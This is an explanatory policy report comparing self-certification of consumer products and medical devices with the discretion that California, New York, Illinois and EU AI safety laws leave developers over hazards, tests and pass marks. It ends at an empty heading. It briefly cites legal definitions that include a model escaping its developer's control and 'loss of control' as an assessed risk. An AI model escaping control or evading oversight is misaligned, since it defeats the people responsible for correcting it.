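# When the regulated party writes its own safety test: consumer products, medical devices and AI

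## Self-certification in consumer products and medical devices

Under self-certification, a product's maker declares, on evidence it has gathered, that the product meets a legal requirement. A large share of the consumer goods sold in the United States and the European Union reach buyers this way, as do many simple medical devices. The maker runs the test before the sale, often after deciding what the test should be, and the authorities may check later. Recent laws on artificial intelligence in California, New York, Illinois and the EU put the developers of the most capable models in much the same position. Self-certification has been used for consumer products and medical devices for decades, sometimes with bad results, so they are a sensible place to start.

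Testing a product for safety involves four decisions: which hazards to look for, what test to run, what result counts as safe enough (the pass mark), and who does the testing. The federal government has made the first three for the brakes on electric bicycles sold in the United States. The mandatory bicycle standard, which also covers e-bikes under 750 watts, requires a bicycle with hand brakes and a rider of at least 150 pounds to stop within 15 feet from the test speed. The company decides only who does the testing, and it may do the testing itself.

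Steve Hansen, a lawyer who represents manufacturers and retailers, pointed out in Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *CPSC introduces program for importers requiring certificates of compliance* (2026) that the bicycle standard covers only mechanics, not lithium-ion cells. So in July 2026, no federal rule required e-bike makers to test for battery fires. A firm that paid a laboratory to test its battery against a standard from UL, a US safety-testing organisation, and a firm that skipped the test could both truthfully certify that their bicycles met every applicable federal product safety rule. That summer, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the agency in charge, proposed making modified UL tests compulsory and took public comments until August 24.

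Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or firm meets a stated requirement. Self-certification is one form of it. A test protocol is a written plan that specifies what the tester examines, how, how often, and what counts as passing. A specimen is the particular item being tested. A standard is a published technical document that sets requirements or test methods, and it is binding only if a law makes it so.

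Testing is called first-party when the maker does it, second-party when the buyer does it, and third-party when it is done by a body that neither makes nor buys the product. A bicycle company that runs brake tests in its own workshop does first-party testing. A supermarket chain that takes kettles from a supplier's shipment and sends them to a laboratory before it pays does second-party testing. The chain wants to protect its reputation and can cancel the order, so the supplier has a reason to care about the result even where no law applies. A third party can still depend on the maker for income, because in most of the regimes described below the maker chooses and pays it.

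### Three kinds of rule

How much the maker gets to decide depends on how the legislature wrote the duty. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the point at which they intervene in a firm's work. Technology-based rules specify what the firm must do or build. For example, the US bans cribs with a side that slides down, and an inspector can check for this design by looking. Performance-based rules specify a result and leave the means open, as the brake test does. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for dealing with them, and usually to follow the plan, but they specify neither the means nor the result.

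Food safety gives the clearest example of a regulated party writing its own safety test. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The plant lists what could contaminate the food at each stage of processing. It identifies the points at which it can remove or reduce each hazard, sets a limit for each point, and decides who will check that limit, how and how often. It also writes down what it will do if a limit is breached, and it keeps records of all this. The department publishes guides, but they are not binding, and the plant needs no approval before it starts. Inspectors may read the plan, look at the records and take their own samples.

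A legislature might hand over so much mainly because the firm understands its own processes better than the agency does. Coglianese and Lazer expect rules that use this knowledge to cost less and work better than rules that ignore it, and managers may comply more readily with rules they wrote themselves. Another reason is that firms can differ widely and their methods can change every few years. A fixed design rule suits an industry in which most firms work alike and the technology is stable, but elsewhere any single prescription will be wrong for many firms. A performance rule, which sets the required results, avoids that problem only if the government can measure those results at a tolerable cost. Coglianese and Lazer find the case for management-based rules strongest where firms are too varied for a design rule and outcomes are too hard to measure for a performance rule.

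The size of the agency also matters, because CPSC oversees thousands of types of product. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes former staff who fear that, after more than a year of cuts, the agency is weaker than ever. It regained a quorum of commissioners only on September 8, 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). An agency in that condition could hardly write a detailed test for every new product, even if the law required it.

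Coglianese and Lazer also use a simple model of the firm's choices to predict when the approach would fail. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*. It learns *M*, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, only after planning, so it must base its first decision on the expected value, *E(M)*. The regulator can adjust two expected penalties, one for not planning and one for planning but not carrying out the plan.

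If *E(M)* is larger than *C*, and *M* turns out positive, the firm will regulate itself without a mandate. If the firm expects planning to waste money but *M* would turn out positive, requiring it to plan is enough. Massachusetts took this approach in its law on toxic chemicals, which requires firms to write plans for using less of them but not to follow the plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, although "at least some" is a low bar and the facilities were reporting on themselves.

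Cases are harder when *M* is negative, meaning the plan would benefit the public but cost the firm. A duty to plan then achieves little unless someone also enforces the plan. If the firm would not have planned by choice either, the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the implementation. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation. They include food safety in it because investigators can rarely trace contaminated meat back to one plant, so the plant bears little of the harm it causes.

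They use a numerical example to illustrate how enforcement can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects no gain. Its expected gain from planning, *E(M)*, is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000. The firm would now rather not plan, and if the law requires it to, it has a reason to hide or blur what it finds. The same reasoning should apply to safety tests, because a firm that must fix every hazard its test reveals has a motive to choose a test that reveals few.

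The regulator must therefore be able to see the firm's data, judge whether the plan fits the data, and check that the firm follows the plan. If the regulator cannot judge the planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect plans that minimise the firm's costs. They point to a 2002 finding by the US General Accounting Office that meat inspectors were stationed in every plant but typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. The wording of the duty can also make the approach fail. If the law requires only "appropriate" procedures, neither the firm nor the inspector can say what would count as a breach. Specifying every procedure would remove the freedom that justified the approach. The Department of Agriculture ended up with a mixture, adding limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the plants' own plans. Most of the regimes below are also mixtures.

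### Consumer products in the United States

US law does not require a manufacturer to prove to the government that a consumer product is safe before selling it. CPSC's general counsel confirmed to congressional investigators that the agency does not review products for safety before launch, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report that argued for giving the agency more power. But if a federal safety rule covers a product, the US manufacturer or the importer must issue a certificate that the product complies. The statute, quoted in the Federal Register (2011), requires the certificate to be based on "a test of each product" or "a reasonable testing program". For anything other than a children's product, this certificate is called a General Certificate of Conformity.

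Few firms will test every lawnmower they make, so much depends on what counts as a "reasonable" testing program. In 2010 CPSC proposed a general regulation to define the term, but it has never issued one. CPSC lists eight product standards that contain their own testing programs, including those for bicycle helmets, cigarette lighters, garage door openers and the flammability of clothing. For other products there is only non-binding staff guidance. CPSC's *General Use Products* recommends a written program, approved by senior management, that gives "a high degree of assurance" of compliance. It leaves the number, frequency and method of tests to the firm's considered judgement. For example, the staff say that a dyed T-shirt, with few components and little variation between batches, needs a very different program from a chemical product that mixes volatile substances.

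The firm may use its own laboratory or any other. It may rely on a supplier's tests of a component if the supplier provides the results and its testing program. The certificate does not need a signature. The firm does not have to retest on a schedule, but the product must remain compliant. CPSC recommends a new test about once a year and after any material change, such as a new paint or a new source of parts.

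In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a performance rule with a management rule attached. The government fixes the hazard, the test and the pass mark, while the firm chooses which specimens to test, how many, how often and in whose laboratory. This gives the firm real discretion, since it can pass an honestly conducted test with an unrepresentative specimen, but much less than the meat plant has.

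Children's products, meaning those made primarily for children of 12 or younger, have faced stricter rules since the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The certificate must rest on tests by a laboratory that CPSC has accepted, and the maker must repeat the tests while production continues, usually at least once a year. A child's bicycle must therefore go to an accepted laboratory for the same kind of brake test that the maker of an adult's bicycle may run in its own workshop. The maker still chooses the laboratory from CPSC's list and pays it. It may even use a laboratory it owns, provided CPSC has accepted the safeguards that protect the staff from pressure.

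All of this applies only when a mandatory rule exists. Many products have no such rule, and the firm then normally doesn't have to issue a certificate. It must still report a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, but only once there is information pointing to one. Voluntary standards are supposed to cover these products, and US law relies on them heavily. The Consumer Product Safety Act directs CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule when that standard would adequately reduce the risk and industry will probably comply with it.

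Committees of private bodies such as ASTM International write most voluntary standards for household goods. Their members include manufacturers, test laboratories and consumer advocates. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, ASTM's bylaws allow employees of a product's manufacturers to fill no more than half the seats on its committee. Consultants and laboratories that depend on those manufacturers for business do not count towards the limit. CPSC staff recently gained a vote on final standards, but an agency official told the House committee that the other members can still adopt a standard over staff objections. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote the standard for inclined infant sleepers while the company was selling one, the Rock 'n Play. A manufacturer can therefore help set the requirements for its own product even when another body publishes the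 standard. Congress has partly addressed this for some children's products. The 2008 act made the ASTM toy standard law and requires CPSC to issue mandatory rules for cribs, strollers and similar products that are at least as strict as the voluntary standards.

Importers must now send the data in their certificates electronically to US Customs and Border Protection, under CPSC's final rule *Certificates of Compliance* (2025). Previously, the firm kept the certificate, gave distributors and retailers access to it, and produced it when the government asked. The new requirement took effect on July 8, 2026 for most imports. It takes effect on January 8, 2027 for goods that pass through a foreign-trade zone, an area that customs law treats as outside the country. Nordqvist (2026), in *US product safety e-filing rules reach foreign-trade zone shipments in January*, still gave that date at the end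 of November. According to CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance and eFiling*, domestic manufacturers must update the content of their certificates and provide one within 24 hours of a request, but they don't have to file them.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Electronic Filing of Compliance Certificate Data Mandated* lists the items in the filing: the product, the certifying party, the rules it certifies to, the date and place of manufacture, when and where the latest test took place, and a contact for the test records. The list does not include the test results. CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, stressed in CPSC (2026) that the program "creates no new testing, certification, or compliance obligations". According to Product Law Perspective's *New CPSC eFiling Requirement* (2026), the agency does not initially plan to turn shipments away for missing data. The filing should help officials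 choose which containers to open, which is useful for a small agency, but it does not show whether a test was any good. An e-bike importer can complete every field without giving any information about the battery.

### The manufacturer's declaration behind the CE mark

The letters "CE" on a European toaster are the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the EU laws that apply to it, though many buyers take them for an authority's seal of approval. Those laws set broad essential requirements, for instance that a machine must not expose its user to electric shock. Private standards bodies then write detailed "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows such a standard gains a legal presumption that its product complies. It may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show by its own reasoning that the product is safe.

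In the simplest procedure, which EU law calls internal production control, the manufacturer assesses the product's risks, tests the product or pays someone else to test it, and compiles a technical file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The manufacturer must usually keep the file for ten years, but nobody outside the firm has to read it unless a market surveillance authority, a public body that buys, inspects and tests products already on sale, asks for it. For riskier goods, the manufacturer must use a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

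The EU and the US have different rules on when a toy needs independent assessment. In the EU, a toy maker that applies harmonised standards covering all the requirements may declare conformity itself. If it departs from those standards, or if no standard covers the hazard, a notified body must examine the toy. In the US, an accepted laboratory must test the toy in either case. The EU rule encourages makers to follow the published standards and reserves outside examination for the remaining cases, where it is arguably most useful.

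Products without a CE regime, such as most furniture, fall under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. It requires manufacturers to carry out an internal risk analysis and keep technical documentation. For a new kind of product with no applicable standard, this comes close to a pure management-based rule, because the manufacturer decides what could go wrong and how to check for it. US federal law has no equivalent general requirement for consumer goods.

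### Medical devices in the United States

Under medical device law, by contrast, the riskier the product, the more the maker has to show before the first sale. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divide devices into three classes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each type of device to one of them by regulation.

Class I covers the simplest devices, such as elastic bandages and manual toothbrushes. Most are exempt from any review before sale. The maker must register with FDA, list the device, follow rules on labelling and manufacturing quality, and report serious injuries. FDA's rules on how a maker must plan and verify its designs do not apply to most of this class, so the maker decides almost entirely for itself which tests to run.

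Most class II devices, such as infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs, need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker sends FDA evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no new kinds of safety question. If it differs, the maker must also provide data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the standard is relative, a mediocre device can pass if its predicate was mediocre. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an earlier device, so a chain of clearances can run back decades without anyone testing any of the devices against an absolute measure of safety. The US Supreme Court similarly described the process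 in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) as concerned with equivalence, not safety. A device of low or moderate risk with no predicate can take a separate route, De Novo classification, and may then become a predicate for others.

Class III covers devices that sustain life or carry the highest risk, such as replacement heart valves. These usually need premarket approval, for which the maker must give reasonable assurance, based on valid scientific evidence, that the device is safe and effective in its own right. That generally requires clinical trials. If the device poses significant risk, FDA must approve the trial plan before the first patient enrols. The agency therefore sees the test protocol before anybody knows the results, while the protocol can still be changed. Few other regimes in this field require this, and it leaves the firm much less room to adjust the test to the product.

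FDA does not normally test the device on any of these routes. The manufacturer, or a laboratory or hospital under contract to it, produces the data. The classes differ in how much of the data an official reads before the device is sold and what the official judges it against.

### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, the manufacturer classifies its own device using a list of rules. Class I, the lowest, includes manual wheelchairs and spectacles, whose manufacturers declare conformity themselves, much as a toaster manufacturer does. No outsider checks an ordinary class I device or its classification before sale. Class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reused in surgery need a notified body, but only for the sterility, measurement or reuse.

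For devices in the higher classes (IIa, IIb and III), a notified body assesses the whole device. It audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical files, taking samples for much of the middle range and checking each device's file for class III and most implants. It mostly judges evidence the manufacturer has produced, but it can demand more tests. Its certificates last at most five years. The regulation tightened both the evidence requirements and the oversight of notified bodies, partly in response to a scandal over French breast implants that had carried a valid certificate.

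Some of these rules may soon loosen under a reform the Commission proposed on December 16, 2025. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the parts that commentators have noticed: easier classification for certain devices, an end to the fixed five-year cycle of recertification, special pathways for breakthrough devices, and predictable timelines for notified bodies. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal but added changes of its own (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). National health ministers have also agreed on a common position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*), which they reached at their meeting of December 8, 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament and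 the member states must still agree on a single text, and the present rules apply until they do.

Moving a device to a lower class would often mean less outside assessment. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing companies, welcomes parts of the ministers' position but warns that fewer independent checks could create safety gaps. The warning may be right, but the association has a financial interest in the matter because several of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from those checks.

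The table sets the regimes side by side. "Firm" means the manufacturer or, for imports into the US, the importer.

| Regime | Who picks the hazards | Who picks the test | Who picks the pass mark | Who tests | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US general product under a mandatory rule | CPSC or Congress | The rule; the firm picks specimens and frequency | The rule | The firm or any laboratory | The firm; CPSC if it asks. Importers file certificate data without results |
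| US general product with no mandatory rule | The firm, or a committee on which makers sit | The same | The same | The firm or any laboratory, if anyone | The firm; CPSC mainly after a defect report or in an investigation |
| US children's product under a mandatory rule | CPSC or Congress, often from a voluntary standard | The rule | The rule | A CPSC-accepted laboratory that the firm chooses and pays | The firm and the laboratory; CPSC if it asks |
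| EU product on the maker's own declaration | EU law in broad terms; the firm's risk assessment fills in the rest | The firm, usually from a harmonised standard | The standard, or the firm's own justification | The firm or any laboratory | The firm; authorities if they ask |
| US device, exempt | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm or its contractor | The firm; FDA at an inspection |
| US device, 510(k) clearance | The firm, with FDA rules and guidance | The firm, often from standards FDA recognises | Equivalence to a device the firm selects | The firm or its contractor | FDA before sale; the public usually gets a summary |
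| US device, premarket approval | The firm and FDA | The firm; FDA approves the plan of a risky trial | FDA, case by case | The firm's laboratories and the hospitals it contracts | FDA in full before sale; the public gets a summary |
| EU device, class I | EU law in broad terms; the firm fills in the rest | The firm | The firm, often from a standard | The firm or its contractor | The firm; authorities if they ask |
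| EU device, classes IIa to III | EU law in broad terms; the firm fills in the rest and a notified body reviews it | The firm, subject to that review | The firm proposes, the notified body accepts or refuses | The firm or its contractor | The notified body before sale, partly by sample; a public summary for class III and implants |

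## What AI safety laws leave the developer to decide

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 partly overlaps with them. All four laws require the developer to study the hazards and write down how it deals with them, as a meat plant does in its food-safety plan, but none sets a test that a model must pass, like the brake test for bicycles.

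Illinois's AI safety law closely follows the definitions and structure of California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must register with Illinois from January 1, 2027 but do not need a published safety framework there until January 1, 2028.

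### The state template

The legislatures chose which hazards the laws cover. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. New York and Illinois use the same definition. None of the three laws covers harm that builds up over many small incidents, such as bad medical advice to thousands of people.

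SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, but leaves most of the content to the developer. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. One is "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer that explained why it rejected a published standard would arguably have described its approach. Another subject is the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model is dangerous, so the developer sets its own pass mark. A third is the use of outside parties to assess risk. The act sets no minimum for this, so a developer could probably comply by saying that it plans to do all its testing in-house.

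Under SB 53, a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, and the state can seek a civil penalty if it does not. This requirement is stricter than the Massachusetts toxics law, which let a firm write a plan and ignore it. But SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model that fails the developer's test. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and release is barred only if the framework itself bars it.

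The developer can also change the framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text therefore appears to let a developer relax a pass mark that its model has missed, release the model the next day and explain the change afterwards. The developer would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release and could not make a materially misleading statement about the risk, so the change would be embarrassing, though perhaps not unlawful.

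The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, is slightly stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act and may consider requiring more disclosure, including of developers' plans and protocols. The only regulations that SB 53 itself expressly authorizes California's Office of Emergency Services to write concern federal incident-reporting rules that could substitute for the state's. New York therefore has clearer authority to demand more detail, but the examples in its act all concern disclosure, and the office probably could not use them to impose a test or a pass mark.

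New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. An amendment later replaced that text with language modeled on California's law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's word "approaches". It adds a yearly outside audit of compliance and requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. That format could make developers easier to compare, but only if they have measured similar things.

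### What the public and the state see

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report, much like a product label, lists the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The law requires only summaries of the results, so the developer need not publish the questions, the scores on each task or the number of attempts.

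The developer may also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be useful to someone who wants to cause harm. But the same exception lets a developer withhold details that another scientist would need to judge the test.

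A firm need not publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states.

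Unlike FDA with a risky device trial, no state official sees the test plan before the test.

### The EU's two sets of duties

The AI Act regulates some uses of AI and, separately, some general-purpose models. The rules for uses are more like the CE marking rules for a toaster. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores people for credit.

For most of these systems, the provider carries out an assessment called internal control, without a notified body. It checks its own quality management system against the act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The main exception is biometrics, where the provider may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards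 or the Commission's specifications covering the requirements. AI that forms a safety component of a product such as a lift generally goes through that product's procedure.

The act requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider therefore has to set its pass mark before the test, which none of the state laws explicitly requires, but it still chooses what that mark is. A firm selling a hiring tool might measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, or how much its error rate differs between men and women, and then decide what gap it will accept. A provider may also conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and falls outside the regime, if it documents its reasoning.

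These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards meant to specify what they require were late. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. "State of the art" is vague, but it gives officials a basis for challenging a weak test. The state laws have no comparable phrase about the quality of an evaluation.

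The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, much as a manufacturer may depart from a harmonised standard. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

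The Code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations that try to bring out the most a model can do, known as elicitation, with at least as much effort as a realistic attacker could manage. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched early and found nobody suitable. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They define the risk tiers themselves, with a safety margin, and explain their reasons to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. They give the office a full report by the time the model goes on the market, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Under the act, the Commission may also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

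### One test under each law

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It could give the model published multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and get a score the same day. Or it could recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, set them harmless tasks that require similar skills, and ask biologists to grade the work. That would take weeks and cost much more. The developer could test either the version it will sell, which refuses dangerous requests, or a version without the refusals.

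SB 53 allows all of these. The developer could set its threshold at the point where volunteers with the model do twice as well as those without it, or where the model outscores the average virologist. The statute gives some support for a high threshold, because it counts only "expert-level assistance" and excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from other sources. A developer could reasonably subtract whatever a search engine would have found. In its public summary, it could then report in a few lines that the model took a biology test and stayed below the threshold. It would break the law if it had promised the volunteer study in its framework but ran only the biology test, or if it said that outsiders had done the testing when they had not.

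Under New York's law the developer could make the same choices, but a framework that specified only "appropriate biological evaluations" would be hard to defend as a description "in detail". Illinois will also leave these choices to the developer. From 2028 an auditor will check whether the developer has met the statutory requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. If the framework provides for a quiz, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran it and does not have to decide whether it was a good test.

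A signatory to the EU Code would have trouble justifying the quiz as its only test. It would need to show that it had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, so testing only the version that refuses harmful requests would probably not be enough. It would normally need an outside evaluator, and it would have to explain its method to the AI Office. It could still choose among several respectable tests and propose the level of risk it found acceptable.

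The high-risk rules would not apply to this test, because answering biology questions with a general chatbot is not a listed use. If another firm built the same model into a hiring tool, that firm would test how the tool treats applicants.

The table compares the rules for the largest developers and, in the last row, for providers of high-risk systems.

| Law | Who picks the hazards | Who picks the test | Who picks the pass mark | Who tests | Who sees the results |
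|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature | The developer | The developer | The developer, or outsiders if it wishes | The public gets a summary; the state gets summaries on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The legislature | The developer, which must describe its method in detail | The developer | As in California | As in California; the state office may require more |
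| Illinois SB 315, framework from 2028 | The legislature | The developer | The developer | As in California; an auditor checks compliance | As in California, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report |
| EU, models with systemic risk | EU law in broad terms; the Code names four | The developer, within the "state of the art" | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office under the Code | The developer and, under the Code, normally an outside evaluator | The AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases |
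| EU, most high-risk systems, from December 2027 | EU law in broad terms; the provider fills in the rest | The provider, or a harmonised standard | The provider, before the test | The provider | The provider; authorities if they ask |

### Which models the laws reach

This discretion matters only if the law covers the model. The state laws apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a frontier model without writing a framework or publishing any risk assessment. It would still have to publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's law does not cover firms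 that only use or build on another company's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If so, a law that uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most capable models misses some of them.

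SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold of 10^26. Another 2 × 10^25 for the next version would bring that version to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. A figure for the original run alone therefore would not show that a model is below the threshold.

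Anthropic's figure apparently includes the later training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed this on social media. If this second-hand report is right, the company's count and the statute's roughly match. They could still differ because developers often train a model partly on text that a larger model has produced, and the state definitions do not specify whether the computing power used to produce that text counts. The preamble to the EU's act includes it.

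So most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall outside the definition. Anthropic itself is probably still covered by the law, because a company that has trained one frontier model is a frontier developer, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceeded the threshold. But the framework has to apply only to its frontier models, and the transparency report is due only when it releases one. Anthropic could lawfully release a model below the threshold without applying the framework to it or publishing a transparency report, though it may well choose to publish the same documents anyway.

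SB 53's whistleblower protections are broader. They cover employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents who report a catastrophic danger from any "foundation model", regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore be legally protected for warning the state about a model that the company had no duty to report on.

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the three states' threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would be covered in the EU but in none of those states. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation on other grounds, and a provider may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expects this to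 affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he conceded that the company cannot see its rivals' figures.

Laboratories usually keep their computing totals secret, so an outsider can rarely tell whether a law with a threshold based on computing power covers a model. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, but only the legislature can change the threshold. A threshold based on what a model can do might track danger better, but someone would have to choose the test, and if the developer chose it, the developer would also be deciding whether the law applied.

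### The argument over leaving method to developers

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report treats this as a first step. After doing their work on the report, some contributors joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that administers the law.

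Coglianese and Lazer's conditions give this defence partial support. Nobody can measure in advance how many catastrophes a model will cause, so a pure performance rule is impossible. A fixed test could also become outdated within months, as models improve and questions leak into their training data. Their other condition for management-based rules, that firms differ widely, fits less well because the state laws cover a handful of large companies that make broadly similar products. Writing a common minimum test for these companies should be easier than writing one for thousands of meat plants, which the Department of Agriculture did for *Salmonella*.

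The statutes also give developers a perverse incentive to write vague frameworks with lenient pass marks. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so the more precisely it promises to test, and the stricter its pass mark, the more ways it has to break the law. This resembles Coglianese and Lazer's example of the firm that would rather not find a costly hazard, except that an AI developer also decides how closely to look. New York's "in detail" requirement discourages vagueness but not a weak pass mark.

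California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed. The act makes reporting mandatory and standardises the headings but not the content under them, so two developers can both report a low biological risk after tests that have almost nothing in common.

Publication may correct some of this. Rivals, researchers and journalists can compare frameworks and criticize the weak ones, and a company that wants large customers may care. How well this works depends on how detailed the summaries are and whether anyone can check them. Ziosi and colleagues say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives no agency an express power to test a model, whereas meat inspectors can take their own samples. The report itself says that California must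 strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make.

### The federal challenge

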